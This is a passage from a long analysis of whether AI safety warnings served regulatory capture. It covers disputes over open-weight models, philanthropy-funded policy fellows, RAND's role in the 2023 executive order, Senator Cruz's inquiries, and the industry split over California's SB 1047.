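A few leaders who were less senior or had left their posts were more worried. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, signed the extinction statement, as did Bill Gates, who no longer held a formal role at the company.

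The survey is evidence against the broadest reading of Ng's accusation, that Big Tech as a whole promotes the fear. It has much less bearing on LeCun's, because he had named the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Lovely left those three out, saying that others had already covered their views. Big Tech and the labs also overlap. Google owns DeepMind, Microsoft had invested in OpenAI, and both Google and Amazon had invested in Anthropic. A Big Tech company could therefore profit from a lab's warnings while its own chief executive reassured shareholders.

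The method was also informal. In *A compilation of tech executives*, Lovely asked readers to tell him what he had missed. He added one reader's suggestion, an interview in which Nadella said that runaway AI, if it happened, would be "a real problem." Cook's and Wei's silence doesn't reveal what either man thinks, and Pichai's remark could easily count as a warning. Interviews also don't show what a company's lobbyists tell officials in private.

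Lovely's evidence about the lab founders is more useful for judging sincerity. In February 2015, most of a year before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote that superhuman AI was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity." He had no product to protect at the time. An unnamed employee of a leading lab told Lovely that the founders' concern was usually genuine, though an insider might be expected to say so.

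One reader objected that this still left room for cynicism. OpenAI began as a safety organization, and Altman seemed to this reader to have talked up the risk to win funding and support, then played it down once that benefited him more. Lovely largely agreed that OpenAI was the best example supporting the objection, though he guessed that Altman had believed what he wrote in 2015. By November 2023 Altman was saying that he didn't think humanity would go extinct, and an essay he published in September 2024 didn't mention extinction.

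The timing fits the reader's theory, but it would also fit a founder who changed his mind, or one whose investors and lawyers wanted him to sound calmer. Using a frightening story to attract money and engineers isn't regulatory capture unless it also produces a rule. It may be dishonest, but it would harm the public in a different way.

### Why rules on open models mattered so much

OpenAI kept its best models on its own servers and sold access to them, so it could watch for misuse, block a customer, fix a fault or switch a model off. A developer that publishes a model's parameters gives up these powers, and users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Complying with a law that requires developers to monitor misuse or be able to shut a model down would be an ordinary expense for OpenAI, but it might be impossible for an open-weight developer.

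Liability rules can have a similar effect. A policy analyst quoted in LinuxInsider's *AI Expert Claims Big Tech Using Fear of AI* warned that contributors to open models might stop sharing their work if the law held them responsible for how other people used it. *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024) points out that laws on releasing models would not hurt OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, which rarely or never release their main models, and would probably help them. It recommends regulating only deployment, meaning the use of a model in a product or service.

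That would protect open developers but do little about users who ignore the law, who are the ones Hinton and Bengio had in mind. Earlier that October, Bengio had compared publishing powerful AI systems to freely distributing dangerous weapons, according to VentureBeat's *AI pioneers Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio clash*. Hinton suggested sarcastically that people "open source nuclear weapons too to make them safer." LeCun replied to Bengio that AI is designed to enhance human intelligence, not to cause harm. But people can use a tool for purposes it wasn't designed for. The comparison to weapons also assumes that the models are that dangerous, which is the point in dispute.

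Both sides argued from the fact that nobody can withdraw a model once it is published. This is a good reason to restrict the release of a dangerous model, but restricting one that isn't dangerous mainly helps companies that sell access to their models. That a rule burdens open developers most is therefore not, by itself, evidence of regulatory capture.

### Evidence of lobbying against open models

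The companies had a motive. In a memo leaked in May 2023, the author, reportedly a Google researcher, warned that open-source AI had been "quietly eating our lunch." The author described open models as faster, more customizable and more private, and said their developers were doing things for $100 that Google struggled to do for $10 million. The memo shows that at least one person at Google saw open models as a serious threat. But its author thought Google should learn from the open-source community and work with it, and did not set out a lobbying plan.

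There was much less evidence that the companies had asked governments to restrict open models. LeCun named three executives but cited no document or meeting, and Ng named neither a company nor a bill. Mozilla's *A Third Way on AI* (2023) said that some people were using the fear of existential risk to propose approaches that would shut down open-source AI, and linked to two articles in support. One covered Altman's Senate testimony, in which he had asked for lighter rules for open-source developers below a threshold. The other was a column in The Information about more than 1,400 submissions to the Biden administration on AI regulation. Generally Intelligent, an AI company, had analyzed them and found that companies were acting in their own interest, presumably including those with open models.

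Altman's license would still have burdened any open model above the threshold, so LeCun's worry had some basis. But the clearest proposals against open models came from non-profits. According to a post carried by Ben's Bites (2024), many AI safety organizations had advocated rules that would have made it a crime to publish models that were already public by January 2024. This supports LeCun's claim that sincere advocates could serve the companies' interests, but not the claim that the companies had asked them to. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* gives a milder account, in which most safety organizations have stayed neutral and a few have proposed policies that would rule out open models as a side effect. Both accounts could be true if advocates became more cautious after 2023, or if they set thresholds without checking which existing models would exceed them.

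In *Keep Open Source Free!* (2023), written two weeks after the summit, Ng reported that senior American officials tended to roll their eyes at warnings that AI could cause human extinction. He found that some people in Washington did want to slow the spread of open models, but because they worried that foreign adversaries would use them. If he was right, the extinction warnings were a weaker weapon in Washington than he had told the Australian Financial Review. He thought the European Union took them more seriously.

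### The accusers' interests and the Mozilla letter

LeCun's employer, Meta, had more to lose from such rules than almost anyone. It published Llama, one of the most widely used families of open models, and earned its money from advertising rather than from selling access to AI. Free models brought it outside developers and put pressure on the prices that OpenAI and Google could charge. LeCun had also argued for open models before the Senate Intelligence Committee on September 19, according to NYU's *Testimony at the U.S. Senate*. A strict rule on large open models would have hit Meta first, and Meta was one of the richest companies in the world, though LeCun presented the dispute as a few companies against everybody else.

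Ng builds and invests in AI start-ups, as OODA Loop notes, and many start-ups save money by using open models. Mistral, a French company that publishes models, had hired Cédric O, a former French digital minister. According to Marcus in *Hinton vs LeCun vs Ng vs Tegmark vs O*, O had "arguably" reversed his position on regulation. These financial interests, like Andreessen's investments, don't make the accusers wrong.

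The case for openness also had supporters with less to gain. Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, an open letter published the same week, had more than 1,500 signatures by November 7 and later passed 1,800. LeCun, Ng, and people from Mistral and Andreessen Horowitz signed it. So did the security expert Bruce Schneier, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa, two researchers from Mila (the institute Bengio founded), and the head of the AI Now Institute, which often criticizes Big Tech. Mozilla itself had a stake, because it had started a company to develop open-source AI.

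The letter was more moderate than LeCun's posts. It accused no company of capture and didn't deny that AI could cause large-scale harm. The signatories accepted that people can abuse open models but said the same was true of proprietary ones, and argued that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. They called the idea that tight proprietary control is the only way to protect society "naive at best, dangerous at worst," and warned that hasty regulation could concentrate power. They also said they disagreed among themselves about how developers should manage and release open models, so a signatory could still support limits on the most dangerous open models.

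The sides LeCun had described later shifted. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Google and OpenAI joined Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia in signing a letter in support of open weights. By then LeCun was directing his criticism mainly at Anthropic. Ng still held that lobbyists had used science-fiction fears to seek regulatory capture. But after Anthropic's Mythos model had proved very good at finding flaws in software, he wrote in *AI Regulations Must Balance Innovation and Risk* that "this time round, there is actually a legitimate risk."

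## Philanthropy-funded policy staff in Washington and London, 2023 to 2024

While LeCun and Ng were arguing with safety advocates on social media and in newspapers, people worried about catastrophic risk were working quietly in and around government. Politico began reporting on them that autumn, first on those in London and then on those in Washington. The critics it interviewed wanted to know who paid these people and whether the same donor had a financial stake in the AI labs.

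The main donor was Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy has close ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many of them consider AI one of the gravest threats to humanity.

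### The Horizon fellows

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which opened in 2022, trains people with technical expertise and helps them find one- or two-year posts in Congress, federal departments and think tanks. According to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, it aims to connect policymaking with new technology, which officials have struggled to keep up with. Open Philanthropy provided the first $2.9 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists another $11.8 million in 2023 from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation.

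Politico reported on October 13, 2023, that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows. Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, a Fortune newsletter, summarized where they worked:

- the offices of Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were leading the Senate's work on AI with Majority Leader Chuck Schumer
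- the office of Senator Blumenthal, whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI
- the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee
- the Departments of Homeland Security, Defense and State
- influential think tanks

Lazzaro called the influence covert, and many of Politico's sources saw a conflict of interest in the funding. Politico also wrote that critics feared a focus on long-term risks would "divert Congress from more immediate rules that would tie the hands of tech firms." Those critics were alleging capture through weak rules, the opposite of Andreessen's charge.

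The complaint about secrecy was partly right. The arrangement was legal under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets non-profits cover the salaries of people on loan to the government, and Horizon publishes a list of its fellows. But someone dealing with a senator's aide on an AI bill would have had to know to check that list.

Horizon describes itself as nonpartisan and says it takes no positions on policy. That only partly addresses the concern, since an organization can influence policy through the people it selects without giving them instructions. A fellow who thinks AI might kill everyone will probably brief a senator differently from one who worries mostly about biased hiring software. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a favorable evaluation for donors, reports that every fellow who had finished the program stayed in policy or public service.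 This is mildly reassuring for anyone worried about fellows leaving for jobs at the labs, although "policy" jobs can include jobs with advocacy groups.

The fellow in Blumenthal's office looks like the most suspicious case, because Blumenthal and Hawley had proposed a licensing body the month before. But Blumenthal had already heard the idea from Altman, who publicly asked his subcommittee for licensing that May. There is also little sign of the diversion that critics feared. In 2023 and 2024 Congress passed neither a licensing law nor the more immediate rules the critics wanted.

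### RAND's part in the executive order

Politico's next investigation, in December 2023, was more closely connected to an actual rule. It concerned President Biden's October 30 executive order on AI and the RAND Corporation, a large think tank that has advised the American government since the 1940s. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, went over the findings in a letter to RAND's president, Jason Matheny, which the committee published in September 2024 (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024).

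According to that letter, Politico found that a senior RAND scientist and several colleagues had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for section 4 of the order, which contains the reporting requirements for AI developers. Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help days before Biden signed the order. Cruz added that all six recommendations a RAND official made to a Senate subcommittee that September appeared in the order. Open Philanthropy had given RAND $16 million that year for work on potential risks from advanced AI.

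RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, said it had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) quotes him as saying that RAND exists to research important topics and share the results. An AI researcher told Politico that RAND's role in making initial recommendations was exactly the problem. Liberty Nation quotes the researcher as saying that a think tank that is the "initial recommender" of key provisions, instead of helping officials carry out their own priorities, has become an "influence operation."

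The two sides largely agreed about what happened but disagreed about whether a think tank should do it. Governments often ask think tanks for ideas, and officials remained free to reject RAND's. The match between the testimony and the order is also weaker evidence of RAND's influence than it seems, because some of what RAND recommended was already administration policy in a softer form. In July 2023, two months before the testimony, the White House had obtained voluntary promises from seven AI companies to test their models and share information about risks.

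Still, RAND wrote drafts, and the president signed an order that resembled them. This is stronger evidence of influence than anything in the earlier disputes over Altman's testimony or open models. But the capture charge also requires that RAND was acting for the labs and that the order helped the labs at the public's expense.

### What the order required

The text in the Federal Register (2023) shows a reporting requirement with no license attached. A company developing a sufficiently large model had to tell the government about:

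1. its training plans, and how it protected the training process from attack
2. who owned and held the model's parameters, and how it guarded them
3. the results of "red-team" tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm, such as helping someone obtain a biological weapon

The requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations. The order also covered any data center with fast enough connections between its computers and a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second. At full capacity, a data center of exactly that size would need a million seconds, or about twelve days, to reach the threshold for models. Real training runs waste much of the theoretical capacity, so a month would be more realistic.

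Hardly anyone had exceeded the reporting thresholds in 2023. When the Commerce Department proposed detailed rules in September 2024, it estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded them, and described "all of these entities" as "well-resourced technology companies." All or virtually all models then in use fell below the threshold, according to the notice (Federal Register 2024). Under the proposed rules, companies above the thresholds would notify the department every quarter and answer its questions within 30 days.

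The department estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or a little over eight weeks of one person's time. At $200 an hour, each company would pay about $67,000 a year, while the computing for a single model above the threshold would have cost roughly $100 million at the time. The estimate may well be too low, as agencies' estimates of paperwork often are, but ten times the cost would still be small by comparison.

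The rule did not apply to smaller rivals that stayed below 10^26 operations, unless they trained models mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins. For those models, the order set the threshold a thousand times lower, at 10^23. EvolutionaryScale, a start-up founded by former Meta researchers, used about ten times that amount to train a protein model in 2024. The rule therefore covered some small developers, but they were not competing with ChatGPT, and the government monitored them because of the danger of biological weapons.

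The burden could have spread to start-ups later, as computing got cheaper. The order required the Commerce Department to keep updating the numbers. Those updates might have prevented this or made it worse, depending on who was advising the department. President Trump rescinded the order before the burden could spread, on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*).

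Cruz nonetheless wrote that the order would "protect powerful and established AI companies." In a July 1, 2024, letter to the National Science Foundation, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) also published, he cited a warning that the order would stop "new companies and competitors from entering the marketplace." The warning came from NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, so the order was criticized by a group representing some of the companies it would supposedly protect.

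### Documented and inferred links to the labs

Critics suspected that RAND and the fellows were serving the labs because of personal and financial connections. Most of these connections are real, but critics made claims about their significance that went beyond the evidence.

| Connection | What is documented | What critics inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy and OpenAI | A $30 million grant in 2017, which came with a seat on OpenAI's board | Its grantees favor OpenAI |
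| Moskovitz and Anthropic | A major investment in 2021 | His grants protect his investment |
| Holden Karnofsky and Anthropic | Open Philanthropy's co-founder married Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei | The foundation and the lab act together |
| Matheny and Anthropic | He served on the trust that helps choose Anthropic's board | RAND shaped the order for Anthropic |
| Blumenthal's fellow and OpenAI | The fellow's previous job was there | The fellow was still working for OpenAI's benefit |

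The OpenAI grant is weak evidence of a financial motive. OpenAI was a non-profit in 2017, so the grant bought no shares, and Open Philanthropy could not have profited from OpenAI's success. The grant did give Open Philanthropy influence over the lab, through a board seat that Karnofsky held until 2021. Cruz got the relationship backwards when he told Matheny that Open Philanthropy was "the charitable arm of these AI companies," because Open Philanthropy had funded OpenAI.

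Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic is a more serious matter. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that he was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million. By 2025 his stake had reportedly grown to about $500 million. A stake that large gives him an obvious interest in AI policy, whatever else he cares about. But he made his fortune from Facebook, whose parent company, Meta, stood to lose from strict rules on large open models. It's hard to say which way his investments as a whole would have pushed him.

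Outsiders tend to find the family tie most startling, and Open Philanthropy disclosed it when announcing the OpenAI grant. The organization said that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario, who was then at OpenAI and was one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers. The Amodeis later left OpenAI to start Anthropic, and Karnofsky joined the company in 2025.

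People this close can agree without conspiring, so James Kwak's concept of cultural capture, which works through a shared outlook, fits the network better than the idea that a lab gives the orders. But it is unclear who influenced whom. Many of these people worried about AI before the labs had anything to sell, and some founded labs because of that worry. A donor who shares it would fund both a lab and a think tank, which would then recommend similar policies without either working for the other.

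Matheny had a clearer conflict of interest, because he sat on a trust with a formal role in running Anthropic while RAND was helping to write rules for the company. Trustees hold no shares in Anthropic. He left the trust in December 2023, and Anthropic said he did so to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. Cruz wrongly described him as a current member nine months later, but Matheny had been a trustee during RAND's drafting. Cruz also pointed to Tasha McCauley, who worked part-time for RAND and had sat on OpenAI's board. She had voted to fire Altman, which makes her a weak example of someone serving OpenAI's commercial interests.

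Open Philanthropy responded to these criticisms mainly with disclosure. It publishes its grants, and Cruz's letter to RAND cites two Open Philanthropy web pages to support the $16 million figure. Moskovitz went further in 2025, transferring his Anthropic stake to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict, according to the Washington Examiner. The transfer removed his personal profit but left an institutional interest, because a charity that holds shares in a lab can give away more money when the lab does well.

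The same article describes an earlier case, based on documents the newspaper obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. Matheny, who worked in the White House from March 2021 to June 2022, brought in Benjamin Buchanan from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Matheny had founded. Open Philanthropy gave the center $97 million between 2019 and 2021. Buchanan then helped design limits on exports of advanced chips to China, a policy that Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep.

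The documents also show that the federal government reimbursed Georgetown for Buchanan's salary every month. Buchanan told the newspaper that he had followed every ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff." Anthropic's support for the policy in 2025 is also poor evidence of why a professor favored it years earlier, when the company had barely begun. According to the article itself, donors often give to people who already agree with them.

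### The comparison with corporate lobbying

Defenders of the fellows reasonably complained that the criticism was disproportionate. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, as Lazzaro notes, but hardly anyone called their lobbyists a covert network. Those companies also had a much more direct interest in the outcome than a foundation did.

Part of the difference is that lobbyists have to register and name their clients, so a senator who hears from Google can discount what Google says. A fellow works in the senator's office, may read drafts before anyone outside does, and speaks as a member of the staff. It is reasonable to worry more about a dollar spent on placing fellows than about a dollar spent on lobbying.

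In December 2023 Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had also helped to pay for AI fellows in Senate offices, through the American Association for the Advancement of Science, a scientific society. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters 2022) described an earlier case, in which the philanthropy of Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive and a heavy investor in AI companies, had indirectly paid some staff in the White House science office. Anyone who objects to Horizon on principle should object at least as strongly to these arrangements, because the money came from companies or investors with a large commercial stake in AI. To its credit, Politico covered both.

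Safety advocates who registered as lobbyists also drew suspicion. In February 2024 Politico wrote about two non-profits that had begun lobbying Congress openly, the Center for AI Policy and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, under a headline calling them "AI doomsayers funded by billionaires." Since the groups were lobbying openly, critics could no longer object to secrecy, but they could still object to the source of the money and to the policy itself.

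### Advisers to the British government

In Britain, questions about influence followed a change in policy. In March 2023 Rishi Sunak's government published a plan for AI that relied on existing regulators and promised light-touch regulation. By June it had appointed Ian Hogarth, an investor in dozens of AI companies, to lead a new £100 million taskforce on the most advanced models. Two months earlier, Hogarth had warned in the Financial Times of a race to build "God-like AI."

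In September 2023, Politico reported that people and organizations with links to effective altruism were helping to shape Rishi Sunak's AI plans. Readers who objected mostly objected to the policy, which they thought neglected present harms.

The British case is thin evidence of capture by strict rules, because Britain imposed none. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. It tested models that companies agreed to show it, and it had no power to demand access, issue licenses or block a release. A lab might have gained some prestige from cooperating, but no protection from competitors. Capture by weak rules is the more plausible accusation, since the labs got a government body that took their technology very seriously but had no authority over them. On that theory, the companies' own access to government matters more than the philanthropists' money. Sunak had met the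 heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in May 2023.

### Cruz's inquiries

Cruz followed up on the press reports in July 2024 with letters to the National Science Foundation, the Federal Trade Commission and the Departments of Commerce and Transportation. He asked each for a list of staff on loan from outside organizations, the work they were doing and their written agreements. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported the letters on July 9.

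This was the best part of his case. Agencies don't have to report such loans to the government's central personnel office, so nobody could easily find out how many AI advisers were on outside payrolls. The White House had said in April that agencies had completed all the tasks due under the executive order within 180 days, while hiring only 150 people for AI roles. Cruz suspected that borrowed staff had done some of the work. One can think the staff were excellent and still think that the public should know who paid them. (One of the places that had hosted a Horizon fellow, according to Politico, was the Senate Commerce Committee, where Cruz was the senior Republican.)

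Cruz's conclusion was much broader than his evidence. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin* announced an inquiry into Big Tech, and Cruz wrote that "large AI technology companies" were advancing an "anti-competitive agenda" from inside the government. His two examples of funders were Schmidt and Moskovitz, who had left Google and Facebook years before and were spending their own money. He also named officials who had once worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Those jobs show where the officials learned about AI, at a time when there were few other places to learn about it.

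In a letter to Attorney General Merrick Garland dated November 21, 2024, and published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Cruz argued that the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British non-profit, should have registered under the Foreign Agents Registration Act. The act requires people who do political work in the United States for a foreign "principal" to disclose it. FedScoop reported the letter when Cruz released it in December. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024) presented it as a request for an investigation, but the letter asks only for documents to help with Cruz's own investigation.

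Cruz listed the Centre's activities. It had sent comments to federal agencies, spoken at a Senate forum and met policymakers in Washington. A draft federal guideline on the misuse of AI models cited it several times. It had also collaborated on research with Britain's AI Safety Institute, which Cruz called the country's "AI regulator," and the two were holding a conference in San Francisco that week.

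All of this shows a foreign organization trying to influence American policy, which is legal. The duty to register applies to agents, meaning people who act at a foreign principal's request or under its direction, control or funding. Cruz described the Centre as a principal but concluded that it must register, without identifying anyone who gave it instructions. Joint research with a British government institute might be a reason to ask whether the Centre acted as an agent, but it doesn't establish that it did.

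Cruz's letter to Garland also contains almost nothing about regulatory capture. He complained that European-style rules would lead to censorship and help China, and said nothing about any lab gaining from them. He didn't mention that Open Philanthropy had also funded the Centre, a link to his earlier letters. Representative Lance Gooden, another Texas Republican, raised foreign influence again in July 2026, when he asked the Justice Department to look into foreign-linked non-profits and "obscure funding streams" in the AI debate (Office of Rep. Lance Gooden, *Gooden Calls for DOJ Probe into Foreign Influence of U.S. AI Policy*).

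## California's SB 1047: who supported and who opposed it, 2024

SB 1047 tested the capture charge more directly than evidence about what people believed or who paid them, because AI companies had to decide whether they wanted a specific set of safety rules to become law. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024. In California, a bill's sponsors are outside groups that help write and promote it. One of SB 1047's three sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement.

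If strict safety rules protect the frontier labs from competition, the labs should have backed this bill. Most of them opposed it.

### What the bill required

The legislature passed the final version at the end of August, by about three to one in each house. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a new model only if training it took more than 10^26 operations and the computing cost more than $100 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for legislators, put the operations threshold at roughly ten times the computing power used to train any existing model.

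President Biden's executive order used the same compute threshold as SB 1047 but had no dollar figure, so it would have reached smaller companies as computing got cheaper. The bill's dollar figure prevented that. If 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million and the price then halved, the same training run would cost $50 million and fall outside the bill. A developer would have to use twice as many operations to be covered again. From 2027 a state agency could change the compute threshold, but it could adjust the dollar figure only for inflation.

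The bill set a separate rule for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further to change its behavior. A company that fine-tuned a covered model took on a developer's duties only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

A developer of a covered model had to do the following:

1. Before training, protect the model against theft, make sure it could shut the model down, and publish a "safety and security protocol," a plan for testing the model and managing its risks.
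2. Before release, assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm," and add safeguards. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.
3. From 2026, hire an independent auditor every year. It also had to send the state attorney general signed statements of compliance and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological or nuclear weapon and at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations.

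Under SB 1047, a developer would have assessed its own model and risked a lawsuit for carelessness. It would not have needed a license, which an agency could have refused under Altman's 2023 proposal.

### How the bill changed

Wiener amended the bill several times, mostly in response to complaints from the industry. The biggest changes came in August.

| Provision | Version of June 2024 | Final version |
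|---|---|---|
| Safety standard | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" to avoid it |
| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | An existing state agency, with a new nine-member board |
| False statements to the state | Perjury, a crime | No mention of perjury |
| Shutdown | Any covered model, on a literal reading | Only models the developer controls |
| Fine-tuning threshold | 3 × 10^25 operations at any cost | The same, if the cost exceeds $10 million |
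| Prices | Uniform public prices for access to covered models and large computing clusters | Removed |

Most of these changes made the bill easier on developers, and the fine-tuning change helped smaller ones in particular. Removing the pricing rule, however, worked against smaller companies. The rule would have barred labs and cloud companies from using prices or access to discriminate unlawfully among their customers, many of which were start-ups. It had little to do with catastrophes, but it protected competition, and a bill meant to entrench the labs is unlikely to have included it. The final bill kept a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups, though the plan depended on funding from the legislature.

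### Where the companies and scientists stood

Most of the companies put their positions in letters. Anthropic (2024) asked an Assembly committee for amendments on July 23, and Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote to Wiener on August 2. On August 21, after the bill was changed, Anthropic (2024) gave Governor Gavin Newsom its view of the new version, and OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener to oppose the bill. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) quotes Google's letter, and the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quotes Meta's.

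| Who | Position | Reason or wording |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | Wanted federal policies "rather than a patchwork of state laws" |
| Google | Opposed | California would become "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI |
| Meta | Opposed | "Unrealistic obligations on open source providers" |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed | Would handicap start-ups and open source "to the benefit of big tech" |
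| Anthropic, July | Support if amended | "Does not support SB 1047 in its current form" |
| Anthropic, August | Leaned in favor | "Benefits likely outweigh its costs" |
| Elon Musk, owner of xAI | Supported | Had long warned of existential risk |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action | Sponsored | Helped Wiener develop the bill |
| Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun | Opposed | Wanted rules for uses of AI, not for models |
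| Fei-Fei Li, Stanford computer scientist | Opposed | Would harm American innovation |
| Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio | Supported | Feared catastrophic risks from advanced AI |

Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) describes the support from Musk and Anthropic as cautious. The amendments did not win over the rest of the industry. In a late August letter published by the technology trade association CCIA (2024), a business coalition complained that the changes left most of the bill's core problems in place.

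Andreessen Horowitz, which said it had investments in nearly 100 AI developers, made the most detailed argument that the bill would help big companies. Its chief legal officer wrote that large software companies have "armies of lawyers" while start-ups would have to pay for outside counsel. The firm was right about some of the bill's text at the time. The fine-tuning rule had no dollar figure, and the shutdown duty could be read to cover models that a developer had already published and no longer controlled. The legislature fixed both problems within the month. The firm also claimed that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law, but the bill's definition of a developer excluded people whose fine-tuning stayed below the threshold.

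Some opponents exaggerated the bill's penalties. According to The Markup, the start-up incubator Y Combinator warned in a letter signed by more than 130 founders that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software." Wiener answered that the perjury clause applied to people who lied to the state about their models. Later in August, the legislature removed the clause.

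### Anthropic's two letters

In its July letter, Anthropic promised to support SB 1047 if the legislature made all the changes it listed. In August its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Newsom that the bill was "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill" and that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, but added, "we are not certain of this." The August letter favored the bill without endorsing it. Some later accounts say simply that Anthropic opposed the bill, which fits the July letter better than the August one. Anthropic may have added to the confusion in 2025, when it endorsed a later California bill, SB 53, and criticized the "prescriptive technical mandates" in the 2024 effort.

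Anthropic fits the capture charge better than any other lab. Amodei told Newsom that the bill was "a feasible compliance burden for companies like ours." His company already had a safety policy of the kind the bill would require and pointed out that some others did not, so the requirement would have cost those competitors more.

Its requests point the other way, though. Anthropic wanted to:

- abolish the proposed Frontier Model Division
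- let the state act before any harm had occurred only in narrow cases, such as a company lying about its safety plan
- delete the pricing rule
- drop the duty of cloud companies to identify customers who buy large amounts of computing
- give developers 15 days to report a safety incident, instead of 72 hours
- allow officials to raise the threshold for covered models, so that the law would apply to fewer of them over time

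Anthropic got the first and third of these and part of the second. A company trying to build a barrier against newcomers would normally want a powerful regulator and a threshold that could be lowered. Anthropic's lobbying looks more like an attempt to lighten the law for every company it covered, including Anthropic. The letters are consistent both with a step toward capture by weak rules and with Anthropic's explanation that nobody yet knew enough about AI safety to write detailed requirements.

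### Dan Hendrycks and Gray Swan

Critics also accused Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety and was one of the bill's main backers, of a conflict of interest. In July, Pirate Wires (2024), an online publication about technology and politics, reported that he had co-founded Gray Swan, a company selling AI safety tools that had launched publicly that week. SB 1047 would require large developers to test their models and undergo audits, so Hendrycks, who had testified for it on July 2, might profit from a market that his own bill created.

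Pirate Wires went further and said that Hendrycks's group had written the bill "in all but name." Nathan Calvin, the group's senior policy counsel, had said on a podcast in May that it gave technical advice while Wiener and his staff made the final decisions. Hendrycks responded to the accusation about money by saying that the audits would check whether companies had kept their promises, as an accounting firm would, and that Gray Swan did not plan to offer them. This didn't fully answer the complaint, because companies would still need testing tools to produce the results that auditors checked, and Gray Swan sold such tools.

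On July 25, Gray Swan (2024) announced that Hendrycks would give up his entire stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and stay on as an unpaid adviser. The company said it took no position on SB 1047 and would not design products to meet the bill's auditing requirements.

Hendrycks did have a conflict of interest, and he gave up his shares only after the press had noticed it. The bill would have covered perhaps a handful of developers at first, so the market for testing them would have been small, although testing methods that became standard there might have spread. The labs would also have paid for the testing. A safety-testing company that profits from a testing law is a bootlegger in Yandle's sense, but this doesn't support the claim that Hendrycks was serving the labs.

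His connection with Musk's company, xAI, is more relevant to that claim. Semafor's *AI safety bill driven by fears Trump would reverse efforts* (2024) noted in June that one of the bill's chief backers was also xAI's safety adviser. Goldman (2024), in *Elon Musk’s xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*, reported that xAI paid him $1 a year and that he held no equity in the company. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that supported the bill, first credited him with giving away about $20 million in AI shares. It then explained in a footnote that this figure referred to xAI shares he said he had turned down, and that his Gray Swan stake was worth far less. If he did turn down the xAI shares, he refused a much larger financial interest in a lab than the one he gave up in Gray Swan.

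### What the labs' opposition shows

Astral Codex Ten wrote that three of the biggest AI companies had proved the capture charge "exactly wrong" by opposing the bill. Their opposition is strong evidence about what they wanted. OpenAI could have kept quiet, and it made itself look inconsistent by fighting a bill milder than the license Altman had requested a year earlier. It is hard to see why OpenAI, Google and Meta would all try to stop a law they secretly wanted, especially when it was close to passing.

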